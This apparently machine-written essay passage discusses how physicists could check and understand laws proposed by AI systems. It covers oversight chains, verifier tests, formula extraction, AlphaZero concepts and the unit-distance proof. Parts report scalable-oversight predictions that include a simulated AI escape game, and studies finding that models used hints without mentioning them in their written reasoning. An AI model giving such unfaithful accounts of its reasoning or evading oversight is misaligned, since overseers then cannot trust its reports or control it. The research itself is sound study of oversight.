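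They also considered chains in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so two links that each succeed 80% of the time give 64%. With the best number of links, they predict the following success rates when the strongest model is 400 general points above the first Guard:

| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
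| Finding a hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

The predicted win rates fall further as the gap in ability between the judge and the system grows. The rate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

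The trend in debate is more encouraging than that number. On a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On one of the other three question sets, though, stronger judges did not do noticeably better. These curves are also hard to apply to physics, because they rely on Elo scores based on how much people like a chatbot's answers. Such scores are weak evidence of who can check a derivation, and none exists for a group of physicists with a laboratory.

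### Tests on physics questions

The researchers could score the judges in these experiments only because they knew the right answers. The same is true of the closest test in physics, reported in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). A model called the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, a second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

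On 86 graduate-level physics questions, 96–100% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, depending on the pair of models. But the provers were right on 93–98% of all 86 questions, so the verifiers had few errors to catch. The reported percentages imply that the three provers made 12 errors in total, and that the verifiers caught eight of these but failed to accept 62 correct answers.

The results were much worse on 37 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although both models were strong. The verifier accepted 21 answers, of which only seven were right. It accepted 70% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.35. If the odds that the superconductor formula is right started at 1 to 100, the verifier's approval would raise them to 1 to 74, while one risky prediction that came true would raise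 them to 1 to 2. The true multiplier could be quite different because the sample is small. The Yale audit also found that many of the exam's physics questions or reference answers are flawed, so some of the 14 accepted answers marked wrong may have been right.

With a weaker pair of models, the answers the verifier accepted were right less often than the others (15% compared with 22% across all subjects in that exam). Sedoc and colleagues think the verifier challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. They also note that a verifier can ask how one step follows from another without knowing much about the subject, but needs to know the subject to notice a factual error. Specialists faced with an unfamiliar definition could make the same mistake, spending their time on the pages they understand and accepting the rest.

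The choice of model judge can also affect the results. In *Physics-R1* (2026), which grades answers to olympiad-style problems, one judge gave some models scores up to 37 percentage points higher than another did, enough to reverse the ranking of two models. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a different problem in quantum field theory, where a model's written reasoning often does not support its final answer, though this happens less with more capable models. A debate about the written derivation could therefore judge it correctly and still lead to the wrong verdict on the formula.

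None of these experiments uses an open question in physics, but physicists could get closer to one by borrowing a design from mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects research papers whose authors later corrected an error, and has AI systems look for the error in the original version, which proved very difficult. Experts made these errors by accident and missed them at first, unlike errors planted for a test. The superconductor group could collect such papers from their own field, choosing corrections published after the models' training ended. Some specialists would judge the original papers and others the corrected ones, with and without an AI critic. This would show how often the critic leads them to a real error and how often it leads them to accept a false one. But people wrote and corrected these papers, so the test could not show how well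 the specialists would judge concepts that no person has used.

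## Looking inside the model and learning from it

If a model produces a concept that no person has used, specialists could try to find out what the concept does inside the model. They might learn why the model produced its law rather than another, or come to understand the law themselves. Either can happen without the other, because a complete account of a network's arithmetic might not teach anyone any physics, and people can understand a law without knowing how anyone thought of it.

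### Turning a network into a formula

In 2016, two graduate students showed a physicist a neural network that competed with the physicist's own calculations in quantum field theory. The physicist, who tells the story in *Physics AI and the future of discovery* (Physics Today), objected that nobody could interpret the network and that it gave no uncertainties. The students spent much of their doctoral work answering these objections.

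A trained network is a kind of formula, but one with thousands or billions of constants. To get a short formula, researchers run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and apply symbolic regression to the data. This is much easier if the network consists of parts with only a few inputs each, because the search for a formula can then handle one part at a time.

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues showed how to train a neural network so that a physical law can be extracted from it. Their network contains two smaller ones. The first takes a pair of bodies and computes a list of numbers, called a message. The second adds up the messages that reach a body and predicts its acceleration. During training, they penalized long messages, so the network kept only the numbers it needed. In a simulated two-dimensional world,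 where a force has two components, it kept two numbers. Each was a mixture of the components of the true force, and symbolic regression recovered the correct force law from them.

Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network to predict the density of dark matter at a point from the structures around it, and extracted a formula from the network. They left the densest regions out of the training data. On those regions, the network's average error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was probably more accurate there because it had less room to fit the peculiarities of the training set.

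In 2022 Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and others applied the method to 30 years of real positions of the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. The system recovered Newton's law of gravitation and estimated the masses, which the researchers had not given it. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, so it only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

Newer software makes such conversions routine. *SymTorch* (2026) describes a package that replaces part of a network with a formula and then runs the hybrid. If the hybrid predicts as well as the original, the formula has captured what that part was doing, at least for the data tested. This worked on some tasks, and for the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection, the formula predicted better than the network it came from.

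Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, use a network's derivatives to break a problem into smaller ones. A function $f(x,y)$ is a sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$ exactly if

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}=0.$$

Kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$, fails this test for $m$ and $v$, but its logarithm passes, so the energy is a function of $m$ multiplied by a function of $v$. A program can then look for each function separately. Raw measurements are usually too noisy for calculating second derivatives, but those of a smooth network fitted to the measurements can be calculated exactly. With noise-free data, the program recovered all 120 equations in a test set based on Feynman's lectures, which no earlier program had done. With noisy data, a statistical test shows which parts of the formula the data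 support.

These, too, are known laws. A formula extracted from a network might not match the network, or it might match a network that is itself wrong about the world. In the orbit study, symbolic regression produced a formula from every sample even though the network had learned no single law. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) warns that a compact formula is not by itself evidence for a new law. It recommends finding the formula's form in one range of collision data, then refitting the constants and testing that form in ranges not used to find it.

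The superconductor group already has a one-line formula, so these methods would not shorten it. The methods would help more with a system like AlphaFold, which produces predictions but no explicit law.

### Concepts inside scientific models

Researchers can also search a network's internal activity for quantities that people already use. They record the activity on many inputs and fit a simple model, called a probe, to predict the quantity from it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* applies probes to DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The probes could read many human chess concepts from its activity, and these concepts became readable at about the point in training when its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

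Human concepts may fit some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that its strongest play depends on. If physics models are similar, people will find familiar ideas mostly in the early stages of a calculation.

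A probe can detect only concepts that researchers choose in advance. To avoid this limit, Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford studied a model trained on protein sequences using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found that, in a single layer, up to 2,548 features corresponded to known biological concepts, such as binding sites. These features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the model's individual neurons. Some features also pointed to entries missing from protein databases.

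But Simon and Zou could name these features because biologists had already labeled thousands of proteins. A feature that matches no label might be a discovery or a quirk of the training data. Finding a concept in the model's activity also doesn't prove that the model uses it. A stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the output changes as the concept implies. If the superconductor system has a feature that follows its unfamiliar definition, the group could strengthen the feature and see which materials' predicted temperatures rise. This would show what the definition does in the model, but not whether it corresponds to anything in a real metal.

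### Written reasoning and actual reasoning

The reasoning that a language model usually writes out before it answers is easier to read than its internal computation, but may not describe that computation accurately. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model's answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

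Another team at Anthropic measured how often this happens by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Later that year, the evaluation group METR tried hints that took several steps of calculation to use, and found that models then nearly always showed the calculation. These models are old, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the contrast between the two results probably will for longer. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it has difficulty doing a long calculation that way.

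A long derivation in physics is therefore likely to reflect much of the work the model did. Even if it does not, people can check it, just as they can check that the schoolbook method correctly gives 95 although the model did not use that method. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that scientists do not submit measurements of brain activity with a new theory, and argues that a machine need not disclose its internal workings either. A proposed law should be judged by whether each step of its derivation follows and whether its predictions come true.

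Physicists would still learn things from faithful reasoning that a derivation leaves out, such as whether the model remembered a result it supposedly had not seen, or discarded thousands of other formulas first. An automatic search log is better evidence of the discarded formulas than the model's own account, because the model does not write the log.

### What it means to understand a theory

The philosopher Henk de Regt says that scientists understand a theory when they can recognize its characteristic consequences in outline without doing an exact calculation. He calls such a theory intelligible. For example, someone who knows that a gas is made of moving molecules can see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. In Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer's theory of superconductivity, electrons pair up because the atoms around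 them vibrate. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so a physicist can guess that a heavier isotope will become superconducting at a lower temperature before calculating by how much.

A short formula can be unintelligible by this criterion. If the superconductor formula combines three properties in a way that suggests no mechanism, physicists can calculate with it but can't see in advance what a change in the material will do, except by studying the formula's shape.

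Intelligibility also depends on what the scientists already know. Kaiser and colleagues argue that people accept a new concept only if someone connects it to concepts they already have. Einstein's spacetime was new, but physicists could connect it to familiar ideas of space and time and to existing geometry. The definition that the specialists could not understand might become intelligible in the same way, if another person or the AI system can identify which known quantities it combines and what it reduces to in a simple metal.

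Mario Krenn and colleagues extended de Regt's criterion to machines in 2022. They describe three ways AI can contribute to understanding: as a microscope that reveals facts nobody could otherwise see, as a source of inspiration for ideas that people then develop, or as an agent that understands something itself and passes it on. For the third, they propose a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions both about new situations. If the referee cannot tell the machine's explanations from a good human teacher's, the machine counts as understanding the theory. Passing shows that the teacher explains the theory well but not that the theory is true, since a teacher could presumably pass with Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy.

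Some phenomena may have no intelligible theory. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes about as much work as simulating every step. People could know the exact law of such a system and still be unable to see its consequences in outline. Wolfram adds that these systems always have some aspects that are easier to predict, and that science has mostly studied those. An AI system could help find more of them.

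### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine that surpasses them comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players lack and taught these concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title.

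AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity $z_t^+$ at each move $t$ of the continuation it chose with its activity $z_t^-$ during a weaker one. They then looked for a list of numbers $v$, most of them zero, such that

$$v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every }t.$$

Each solution is a candidate for a concept that led the system to choose its plan. Nobody has to label concepts in advance. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* notes Collin Burns's argument that methods without such labels should therefore still work on systems that know more than people do.

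To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that version got better at similar positions it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

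Each grandmaster then solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for these puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
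| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3, because the results varied so much between concepts. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance.

What the players learned is less certain. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They present the study as a proof of concept.

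The method also produces no description in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king, and several moves later gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a lasting advantage. In another, it makes an odd pawn sacrifice near its own king. Schut and colleagues admit it is not obvious what the two plans have in common. A grandmaster who sees such a plan in a new position satisfies something like de Regt's criterion, but could not publish the idea for others to examine.

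Physicists might learn from a machine's solved examples, as chess grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero. But the grandmasters could safely imitate AlphaZero because its results prove that it plays better than they do. A physicist who learned from a model how to judge which materials should superconduct would also learn its mistakes, unless laboratories had first tested the model's predictions.

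### A companion paper for an AI proof

In 2026, mathematicians went further and put a machine's idea into their own words. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. For example, if neighboring points are 1/5 apart, a point far from the edges has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 equals both $5^2+0^2$ and $3^2+4^2$. With the best spacing, a grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$, so the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

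In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to complex numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Richer number systems also include numbers such as $\sqrt5$, and behave like higher-dimensional grids flattened onto the plane. Erdős kept the number system fixed and let the grid grow, while the model kept the grid's size bounded in each dimension and let the number system grow. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had missed this because anyone who tried a single richer system in the obvious way would have got Erdős's result again, whichever system they chose. They would therefore have had no reason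 to try a sequence of them.

The mathematicians also simplified the proof. The model had controlled how many different primes behave in its number systems, which required a delicate balance. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, and the published example uses 101. The result takes a few pages and requires about a semester or two of graduate number theory. In that example, the exponent is

$$1+6.24\times10^{-38}.$$

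With an exponent this small, the formula guarantees more than $2n$ pairs only once $n$ has about $5\times10^{36}$ digits. Nobody could have tested this version by counting distances between actual points, so confidence in it had to come from its derivation.

Thomas Bloom writes in the companion paper that the proof has taught people a moderate amount about the problem. The proof shows that number theory has more to offer this kind of geometry than people suspected, but it provides no powerful new geometric tools. Sawin's comments are better evidence of understanding. He sketches how the method would apply to two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about unit distances in three dimensions, and finds serious obstacles in both. Sawin could see where the idea would run into trouble without carrying out the full calculation, which is the ability de Regt describes.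 Others have also built on the proof. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites one paper by Sawin with an explicit bound and another on improving such bounds.

The proof may have been unusually easy to absorb. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the list is $k$ bits long and the reconstruction takes time $t$, the measure is roughly $2^k+t$, because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible lists. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit, although it is worth more than that to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. Gowers guesses the whole list is fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to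 look for one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system, working without internet access, later arrived at the same central structure.

A law built on a concept nobody has used would need a much longer list of hints. Victor Wang thinks fewer people might have been willing to check the details if the simplified argument had been even a bit longer, and the Yang–Mills proof is far longer.

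The nine mathematicians could also read the model's written reasoning. Arul Shankar reports that most of it concerns attempts to find a counterexample, and that the model worked methodically once it had reached the crucial idea. Some of its choices remain unexplained. For example, it built its number systems from extensions related to the number 3, although those related to 2 turned out to be simpler to work with. One line of the reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind, but nobody knows whether that was the reason, and not knowing made no difference to the check. Gowers also thinks much of the actual thinking could have happened outside the written reasoning.

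### Whether a tested law needs to be understood

Others share Sutherland's view that reproducing a model's outputs matters more than interpreting them. Admir Greljo, a theorist at the University of Basel, told Malone that even if AI systems did research entirely on their own, people could verify the results by repeating the calculations and testing the predictions. Malone adds that reproducing a result may require knowing the model's design and training conditions. Particle physicists usually share these details, but AI companies often don't. Repeating a calculation also cannot expose a false assumption that everyone makes.

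The philosopher Eamon Duede separates how scientists find a hypothesis from how they justify it, and argues that a model's opacity does no harm if they justify the finding by other means. One of his examples is a neural network that DeepMind researchers trained in 2021 to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. They measured which inputs affected its predictions most, and three stood out. Mathematicians used these three to guess a formula, which held for large collections of knots. They then constructed knots that violated it, corrected the formula, and proved the new version. Nobody needs to know how the network worked to accept the theorem, because the proof does not rely on it.

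This is convincing for knots because a proof covers all of them, but a laboratory test covers only the conditions tested, and critics of opaque laws worry about the others. The ideal gas law says that the pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to its temperature. Someone who knows that the derivation treats molecules as points that don't interact will expect the law to be inaccurate when the gas is dense, because the molecules then take up much of the space. At 0 °C and 1,000 atmospheres, nitrogen fills about twice the volume that the law predicts. Someone with only the formula and measurements near ordinary pressure would have no reason to expect this.

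In a similar example, Wolfram trained small neural networks on part of a smooth wave. They matched that part but failed to continue the wave, and neither more training nor a larger network fixed this. Changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input changed the continuation, so the networks' predictions outside the data depended on their design rather than on the wave.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan takes a position between the two sides. As Kaiser and colleagues explain, she thinks the details of a program often do not matter. A scientist who only needs a factorial, for example, can ignore which method the program uses to calculate it. In her view, the problem arises when scientists lack evidence that connects what the model does to the phenomenon it describes. By this standard, the superconductor group can ignore the network's internals but still has to establish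 whether the three properties in its formula really control superconductivity.

But scientists can understand a law and still misjudge its limits. From the late 1960s, many physicists took the theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer to imply that nothing could superconduct much above 30 or 40 kelvin. In 2015, experimenters found that hydrogen sulfide superconducts at 203 kelvin under about 1.5 million atmospheres of pressure, apparently by the same mechanism the theory describes.

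So Duede seems right about using a law within the range where people can test it, but the critics have the better case beyond that range. There, scientists can at least use an intelligible theory to work out what might go wrong and which measurement would reveal it. An opaque system might offer some of the same help. The superconductor group could ask it under what conditions the formula should fail and by how much, then measure a material under those conditions. A correct blind prediction of failure would be good evidence that the system can identify the limits of its own law.

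Sarah Demers, the chair of physics at Yale, is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society. She says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* that physicists disagree about how well a researcher must understand the model behind a result, but agree much more widely that whoever signs a paper is responsible for its contents. She thinks this responsibility requires some way of validating the model's output.

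### Physicists who no longer calculate

People who can validate such results mostly learned how by doing long calculations themselves. According to a December 2026 article on 虎嗅网, young physicists acquire intuition and judgment through calculation. The article reports that Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, who helped create TheoPhysEval, is not taking new doctoral students for now. Another article on the site reports that physicists are sharply divided over whether to give up physics done by people in exchange for answers.

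AI first took over the kind of project that beginners learn from. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a research calculation at the level of a second-year graduate student. Students at that stage usually get a well-defined project at his institution. But 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026) points out that the main purpose of a student project is to train the student, not to produce a paper. At a conference session for early-career physicists in March, Schwartz said that AI will keep getting better at physics and people will not (Chua, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, 2026).

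Physicists have given up skills before, arguably without harm. Leonhard Euler calculated long strings of digits by hand, which no student does today. The 4gravitons blogger argues that programming a numerical calculation still teaches some of what Euler's work taught, such as being specific, but doubts that handing the work to a language model does. Demers, who is more open to the change, recalls that some American doctoral programs used to require German because important papers were written in it, and she expects AI to make some of today's requirements obsolete too. New undergraduates in her group might spend five months before they made a meaningful plot, and they could now reach interesting questions sooner. But she thinks it is risky for beginners to use a language model as a thinking partner, because they may not notice when it goes wrong.

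These are opinions, and the measured evidence comes from other fields. One study covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The doctors were experienced, so this suggests that even experts can lose a skill quickly. However, the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else may have caused the drop.

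An experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey is more relevant to the worry about training physicists. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and caused almost no loss on the exam.

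Spotting a growth on a screen and learning school mathematics are different from deriving a law of nature, so these percentages are weak evidence about physics. Still, the result with hints is encouraging because it suggests that the harm depends on how students use AI. Physicists could have students rework machine-made derivations, as the nine mathematicians did with the unit-distance proof, and find where each argument would fail if an assumption changed. But the mathematicians already had decades of training between them, and nobody knows whether a student could acquire the same judgment from such exercises alone.
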